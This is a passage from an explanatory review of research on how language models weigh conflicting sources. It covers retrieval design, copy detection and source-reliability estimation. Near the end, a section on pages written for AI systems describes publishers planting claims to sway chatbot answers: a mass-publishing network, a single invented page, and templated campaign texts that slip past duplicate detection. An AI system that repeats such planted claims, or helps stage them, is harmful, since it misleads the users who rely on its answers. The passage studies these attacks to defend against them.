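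The failure to use this ability is clearest for the disease estimates. There, the analyst accounted for 74% of all the sources' influence on Opus 4.5 with a sensible method alone, 75% with valid statistics and 84% with impossible ones, even though Opus had identified the fault in 96% of its separate reviews. For customer retention, where the statistics were most obviously impossible, the figures were 60%, 72% and 60%. The impossible statistics therefore neither raised nor lowered the analyst's influence compared with the method alone. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed much the same pattern for retention.

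Noticing a fault often didn't change the answer. In the retention thread, models questioned the interval in 12% to 29% of their written reasoning. When they did, they still endorsed the analyst about half to three-quarters of the time. In one example, Sonnet called the interval suspicious but still estimated retention at 52–55%, close to the analyst's 49% and far from the others' 82%.

### Why prompts to check the numbers made models sceptical of everything

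Pradhan and Goley tried three prompts. A general instruction to think critically had almost no effect. An instruction to verify that each source's statistics were consistent lowered reliance on the impossible statistics for all six models, but also on the valid ones. The third prompt was a checklist that named the exact kinds of fault, which a real user wouldn't know in advance. It changed reliance on the analyst as follows:

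| Model | With impossible statistics | With valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that no prompt produced real discernment. That seems slightly too harsh for GPT-5.4, whose reliance on the impossible statistics fell by 0.22 while its reliance on the valid ones fell by only 0.04. But Sonnet's reliance on sound evidence fell a lot, and two of the models relied more on the analyst whether the statistics were valid or impossible.

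The likely reason is that a model reading the whole thread no longer has a usable signal of which numbers are wrong. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo, then tested the classifiers on a subject not used in training. When a claim appeared alone, the classifiers averaged 0.87 and 0.88 at separating valid from impossible statistics, where 0.5 is chance. In the four-source thread, they scored only 0.52 and 0.56, though they could still tell a suitable method from an unsuitable one. If the model has no usable signal of which numbers are wrong, an instruction to be careful can only change how it treats statistics in general.

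Researchers outside Anthropic and OpenAI can't examine the internal activity of Claude or GPT-5.4 in this way, so the explanation may not fully apply to those models. Pradhan and Goley suggest that training is the underlying cause. Published statistics are nearly always consistent, so a model can learn to treat analytical writing as a sign of quality without learning to check the figures.

### Recognising the better source and following it

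*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests separately whether a model knows which source is better and whether it acts on that knowledge. In its 500 scenarios, sources disagree about a fact, such as where an object is. In the main test, one source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked the model to say which source had the better record and, separately, which answer it supported. They then swapped the two records and asked again.

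The rule used earlier for estimating trust from a record gives the better source a reliability of 0.8 and the other 0.5, so the better source's answer is 80% likely to be right. A learner who has to pick one answer should always pick the better source's, and swapping the records should change the choice every time.

The benchmark covered 13 models. The table gives results for six of them, with the last four columns showing how many percentage points each change moved the model's choices, ignoring direction:

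| Model | Identified the better record | Records swapped | Separate evidence | Time of event | Order in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | 8.2 |

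The others were five smaller or older Qwen models and two InternVL3.5 models. All six models in the table could identify the better record almost perfectly, but only GPT-6 Sol always followed it, and Qwen3.8-27B ignored it completely.

When facts can change, a learner should consider the time of each event, because a later sighting of an object is better evidence of where it is now, but should ignore the order of reports in the text. GPT-6 Sol came close to the ideal on both. The time of the event moved Qwen3.5-27B, which isn't in the table, by 52.3 points, and the order of the text moved it by 43.7.

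The results for separate evidence depend on how the scenario is set up. GPT-6 Sol barely responded to it in the test shown in the table. In another test, two speakers agreed, and the researchers changed only whether they relied on the same original record or on separate ones. This moved GPT-6 Sol by 42.3 points and GPT-5.4 by 75.0.

Qwen3.5-27B treated copies roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Repeating a report moved its choices by 2.0 points, adding a second speaker who relied on the same record moved them by 5.7, and giving that speaker a separate record moved them by 58.7. Qwen3.5-27B did much better than the older models did with repeated tables, perhaps because it is newer, but the scenarios also specified which record each report came from, which web pages often don't.

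An ordinary accuracy test could miss most of these differences. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the question, all six models in the table answered correctly at least 96.8% of the time.

Prompting can lead models to use a source's record that they would otherwise neglect. Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts to three Qwen models just before the models chose between sources. For Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the effect of swapping the sources' records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging the same facts by source made no difference, but adding a rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. Qwen3.6-27B reached 65.0 points with the same additions to its prompt.

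Instructions probably worked better here than in the workplace thread because these models could already tell which source had the better record and only needed to act on it. Being able to tell wasn't enough for Qwen3.5-9B, which identified the better record 87% of the time. Even with the rule, swapping the records moved its choices by less than one percentage point.

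## How should a retrieval system weigh its sources?

Language models often give too much weight to repeated pages and too little to a source's record, even when they can recognise both. Developers can therefore do some of the weighing in the software that fetches the pages, before the model reads them. Such a system would work in five steps:

1. Trace where each page got its information.
2. Group the pages that share an origin.
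3. Estimate how reliable each group's source is on this subject.
4. Combine the groups.
5. Answer, report the disagreement or decline to answer.

Suppose a user asks whether a certain medicine is safe to take with grapefruit juice, and the system starts at even odds. It finds four pages that say yes and two that say no. The four "yes" pages all repeat one original source, which is right 70% of the time on such questions. The two "no" pages are independent and are right 70% and 80% of the time.

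If the system counts every page separately, each of the four "yes" copies multiplies the odds on "yes" by 7/3, while the two "no" pages divide them by 7/3 and by 4. The odds come to about 3.2 to 1, which is a 76% probability that the answer is yes. If the system counts the four copies as one source, they multiply the odds by 7/3 only once. That cancels the weaker "no" page and leaves an 80% probability that the answer is no.

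Partial mistakes in grouping matter too:

| How the system groups the pages | Probability of "no" |
|---|---|
| Counts all six separately | 24% |
| Groups the copies but misses two | 42% |
| Groups the copies but misses one | 63% |
| Groups the copies correctly | 80% |
| Groups the copies, but also treats the weaker "no" page as a copy of the better one | 63% |

### Tracing pages to their origin

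Copying is common in news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran copy-detection software on 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019. It linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet, and the real share is probably higher because the sample left out many matching articles. Of 150 linked pairs they examined, 52 carried the same news agency story and 40 came from outlets with the same owner. Another 27 shared only standard text, such as a login notice, and weren't copies.

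The software compares runs of five words. It caught 92% of reprints that the researchers had edited the way newspapers edit agency stories, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. In the grapefruit example, "yes" would win only if the software missed at least two of the three edited reprints. At a 92% detection rate, it would have about a 22% chance of missing at least one, but only a 2% chance of missing two or more. If a language model had reworded the three copies, the system would be back to 76% for "yes".

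Names and numbers are harder to disguise than wording. A reporter who covers an event independently usually finds another witness or number, while a reworded copy mostly keeps the original ones. Metales and colleagues therefore flagged an article as a copy if less than 40% of its names, numbers and quotations were new. The test caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites by three language models and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the articles in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists tend to add new details.

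Two documents can also share an origin without either copying the other. A clinical trial often produces several papers with different titles and results. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, give the example of a migraine drug whose main trial led to a later paper on the same patients. The trial's registration number connects the two papers, even though comparing their text might not.

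In their September 2026 study of record grouping, Liu and colleagues prove that text alone can't always reveal a common origin. Suppose two pages both say that a medicine is unsafe with grapefruit juice. Each writer may have checked separate research, or the second may have reworded the first page's claim. If both histories would produce exactly the same text, a program that sees only the text must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. They show that a perfect text-only method exists only if identical text always implies the same origins.

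This rules out certainty, but a program could still be right most of the time. This limit also applies only to the visible text. Publication dates, links, ownership records and registration numbers can distinguish histories that the text alone can't, so a system should store them with each page.

### What grouping mistakes do to a model

When a system shows grouped pages to a model, the way it divides them affects the answer. Liu and colleagues gave four small open models the same four 40-word passages from one document, in the same order, either as a single record or as four. Splitting the passages into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10.27 to 32.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions.

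They also tested the opposite mistake by merging passages from four separate documents into one record. This lowered the probability of the answer the passages supported by 9.13 to 31.79 points. Grouping too much can therefore do about as much damage as grouping too little.

Some of this effect came from the extra labels and headings that four records need. When the researchers gave both versions the same number of slots and the same total length, the effect stayed in the same direction in all 16 comparisons but shrank to between 0.63 and 13.33 points. These smaller figures are better evidence of how much the division itself matters, while the original, larger ones are closer to what would happen in a system that adds a record for every page.

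Pages with a common origin may each contain something useful, such as the dose at which grapefruit juice becomes dangerous. A retrieval system can put these details in a single record and still count the source only once. Showing a model all four passages from one document, in one record, raised the probability of the answer they supported by 2.91 to 29.82 points compared with showing one passage.

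### Estimating reliability by subject

In the grapefruit example, the system was given each source's reliability. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduces RA-RAG, a system that estimates reliability by truth discovery, using the sources' answers to a set of test questions. It then answers users' questions by a weighted vote among the four most reliable sources that have relevant information.

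In one example, two sources gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series, and a third gave November 2017. An unweighted majority vote chose 2018. RA-RAG had estimated that the first two sources were right only 26% and 32% of the time and the third 89%, so it chose 2017, which was correct.

The researchers tested RA-RAG on simulated sources of varying reliability. They used 200 questions to estimate each source's reliability and 1,400 others to test the system's answers. With 1,000 sources and GPT-4o mini as the model, RA-RAG answered 76.8% of questions correctly, compared with 78.0% when it used every source, and it processed 99.1% less text. Accuracy fell to 68.9% when the system chose the four most reliable sources without checking whether they had relevant information.

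They also estimated the reliability of three real sources and compared the estimates with fact-checkers' verdicts or their own checks:

| Source | Estimated reliability | Measured reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| A social media account for breaking news | 66.0% | 73.8% |

These estimates are fairly good, but politicians' claims get a lot of coverage to check them against. Hwang and colleagues say that their method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources. It also needs regular updates, and hackers who take over a reliable account could do harm before the next update.

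RA-RAG would still get the grapefruit question wrong if it treated each page as a separate source. Its weights rise linearly with reliability. With two possible answers, a 70% source gets a weight of 0.4 and an 80% source gets 0.6. The four "yes" pages would total 1.6 (4 × 0.4) and the two "no" pages 1.0 (0.4 + 0.6). Log-odds weights would also favour "yes", giving it a probability of 76%. Better reliability estimates wouldn't fix this, because both methods would still count the one source behind the "yes" pages four times.

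In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) used a simpler method, multiplying how closely a page matched the question by a fixed reliability rating for its type of source. A page with a match of 0.9 from a source type rated 0.5 would score 0.45 and rank below a page with a match of 0.7 from a type rated 0.9, which would score 0.63. In a collection of 120 health documents, this method raised the share of suitable documents among the top five from 48% to 72%. But the collection's labels identified the weak sources, and a misleading website is unlikely to label itself unreliable.

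Neither system estimates reliability separately for each subject. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) points out that RA-RAG gives each source a single score. Suppose the better "no" page comes from a site that is right 80% of the time about medicines in general but only 60% of the time about food and medicines. Using the narrower figure lowers the probability of "no" from 80% to 60%. If the narrower record is short, a sensible system would start from the broader figure and adjust it as evidence about the narrower subject came in.

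### Combining reports that are partly independent

Counting each group once is right for exact copies, but many pages with a shared origin are neither exact copies nor fully independent. *Split the Labor* (2026) proposes discounting such pages with the earlier formula for the effective number of sources, using the correlation between the pages' assertions given the true answer. At a correlation of 0.5, the four "yes" pages would count as 1.6 pages, and the system would be 71% sure of "no". *Split the Labor* doesn't claim that the formula is exact for yes-or-no reports, and hadn't tested it.

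*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* gives exact figures for one case, in which three reports from one source agree and each report is right 65% of the time. The table compares them with the discount formula:

| Correlation | Exact worth in independent reports | Worth by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The formula gives the reports slightly too much weight in between, but it is much closer than counting all three or only one. The error in estimating the correlation will probably be larger than the error in the formula.

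A developer could instead just tell the model to count each source once. In the medical study, GPT-5.5 always identified the independent trial when Krishna and colleagues asked it directly. But in separate tests on the same three topics, it marked a second paper from the original trial as independent confirmation every time. On two further topics, it made this mistake in four out of five attempts. The mistakes stopped when the researchers added study identifiers and told the model to combine the evidence by trial. Two topics is a small sample, though, and results for other models were mixed.

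Telling a model to count only the first report from each source can do harm when the reports aren't copies. In the double-counting experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction, and when reports from one source had unrelated errors, it raised the average squared error of their answers by 0.044. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction raised the error by 0.030 in that case but lowered it by 0.030 when the reports were exact copies. So a developer should test whether such an instruction improves accuracy for the particular model and kind of source, and not just whether the model obeys it.

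When the system has a usable estimate of the correlation, software can do this arithmetic more dependably than a prompted model. The model would still be useful for reading each page and working out which answer it supports.

### Answering, reporting the disagreement or abstaining

As with the paracetamol dose, how probable an answer must be before the system gives it depends on the harm a mistake would do. An 80% chance that the medicine is unsafe with grapefruit juice is enough to advise against the juice, but recommending the combination would take a more than 80% chance that it is safe. If neither answer is probable enough, the system should report that the answer is uncertain.

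When sources disagree, a retrieval system should describe the disagreement. For example, it could tell the user that four pages support a claim but all repeat one source, while two independent pages contradict it. That is more helpful than saying only that sources differ.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check whether an answer acknowledges conflicts like this. The method divides the answer into claims, then labels each retrieved page by whether it supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. A claim counts as conflicted if some pages support it and others contradict it. An answer that states both sides should have fewer conflicted claims, because a page that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it.

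Showing a model these conflicts and asking it to answer again improved its accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 82.60% to 85.03%. A prompt that only encouraged the model to pay attention to the evidence raised its accuracy to 83.87%. On questions with conflicting pages, the second attempt corrected 64% of the model's wrong answers and changed about 4% of its right answers to wrong ones.

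The method gives every page equal weight. In a small further trial, the researchers had a model judge how trustworthy the pages were before it answered again. Accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%, or about one more correct answer in 600. This is weak evidence about whether weighing sources by reliability helps in general, because the trial used the model's own judgments of the pages, and models are often poor at acting on such judgments.

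In one of the spoiled answers, the model had correctly said that it's legal to chew gum in Singapore but not to import or sell it. It changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing it was illegal too. The model had evidence that the pages disagreed, but none about which of them to believe or whether they had copied each other.

### Pages written for AI systems

Sites may copy a claim innocently, but some publishers now put out pages mainly to influence what AI systems say. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) describe two cases in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*. In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested leading chatbots on claims from a Kremlin-linked network of sites. The network published millions of articles a year that hardly anyone read, and the chatbots repeated its claims in a third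 of the responses. In 2026, a journalist put an invented claim on a personal web page, and mainstream AI assistants were repeating it as fact within a day.

The journalist needed only one page, so volume can't be the whole explanation. Einarsson and colleagues cite follow-up research on the network that attributes more of the problem to "data voids", questions that few reliable sources have covered. If the grapefruit search had found only the four "yes" pages, a system that counted them separately would assign "yes" a probability of 97%. Grouping them would lower this to 70%, and the system could then decline to answer. Even 70% would be too high if the original source had planted the claim, because its record on other questions is weak evidence of its reliability on a claim it has a reason to fake.

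Grouping copied reports does help a model reject false claims. Metales and colleagues added invented claims to 15,084 real news articles and had a language model, phi4, judge whether the claims were true. Given every report, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. Given one report from each group of copies, it accepted 9% if the copies were exact and 14% if a language model had reworded them. Reworded copies with invented details were harder to detect, and phi4 accepted 34% of those false claims. Grouping also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2, a smaller model.

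A campaign can also spread the same message through different kinds of text. Liu and colleagues wrote four differently styled texts from a single brief about a fictional product, and did this for 48 pairs of products. Presenting the texts as four records instead of one raised three models' support for the product by 10 to 27 percentage points, but lowered Mistral 7B's by 4 points. Software that looked for shared wording missed every group of texts. A program that compared meaning found them, but these texts followed deliberately regular templates, and real campaigns may not.

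No method here deals with outlets that agree on a false claim but write about it separately. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, phi4 accepted 60% of such claims whether or not the system grouped its reports, because there were no copies to find. A rule requiring two separate groups of reports before accepting a claim accepted all of these false claims and rejected the half of the true claims that had only one source.

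Developers who test their systems against such attacks should include false answers that the model already finds plausible. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* notes that this is the most dangerous case and that tests with arbitrary wrong answers can miss it.

### Should a system use only trusted sites?

The simplest defence against planted pages is to search only an approved list of sites. Einarsson and colleagues compared a similar restriction with open web search before Iceland's 2026 referendum on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. They put 287 questions to a public information service, once with the model limited to about 670 articles that the service had already vetted and once with the model able to search the web.

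Five reviewers, all social science students, judged whether each answer addressed the question. They judged that 91.5% of web answers did, compared with 48.5% of answers from the vetted articles. But they objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers, mostly because they thought it untrustworthy. The figure was only 6% for answers from the vetted articles, though the only objection they could make there was that a source was out of date.

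The vetted articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so they couldn't cover much of the 2026 debate. When they didn't contain an answer, the model usually reported this. This counted as a failure to answer on the reviewers' form, but it is what a careful system should do. When the model did answer from the vetted articles, reviewers thought 87% of its answers were nearly ready to publish, compared with 72% of its answers from the web.

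A fixed list can also exclude good sources that are new or local. If the better "no" page in the grapefruit example came from a new, unlisted site, removing it would leave the system at 50%. A site that the system never consults also can't build the record it would need to get onto the list. Established institutions keep their advantage even on subjects where they are no longer the best source. Einarsson and colleagues add that a list gives editorial power to whoever maintains it, which is awkward for a public body during a referendum.

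One reply is to use the list to set a starting level of trust and let checked answers change it. An unlisted site would then start with less trust than a listed one, but still with some. This is better than a fixed list if the system actually checks new sites. Checking them only by agreement with other sources would bring back some of the same bias, because when a site is first to report something, few other sources are available to agree with it. RA-RAG underestimated the reliability of the breaking-news account, though it underestimated that of one of the politicians by nearly as much.

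Another reply is to judge kinds of pages instead of whole sites. In the Icelandic study, reviewers objected to eight citations of Vísir, a mainstream news site. The ones they called untrustworthy were all opinion pieces by members of the public, not the newsroom's reporting. A list that included or excluded the whole site would have been wrong about part of it.

These replies also make it easier for dishonest publishers to be included, since new sites run by a local doctor and by a campaign can look the same at first. The system should decide how much of that risk to accept based on the question. Official sources cover the maximum dose of a common medicine well, and a mistake could be serious, so a strict list is justified and excludes little useful information. For the opening hours of a village clinic, the clinic's own unlisted page may be the only good source.

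A developer who wants a strict list has to enforce it in software rather than through the prompt. Einarsson and colleagues' web search had a list of preferred sites in its prompt. When they ran the questions with and without that list in a separate test, it raised the share of citations to listed sites only from 12% to 21%. They also suggest letting users choose which sites a search may draw on, but few mainstream systems offer this.
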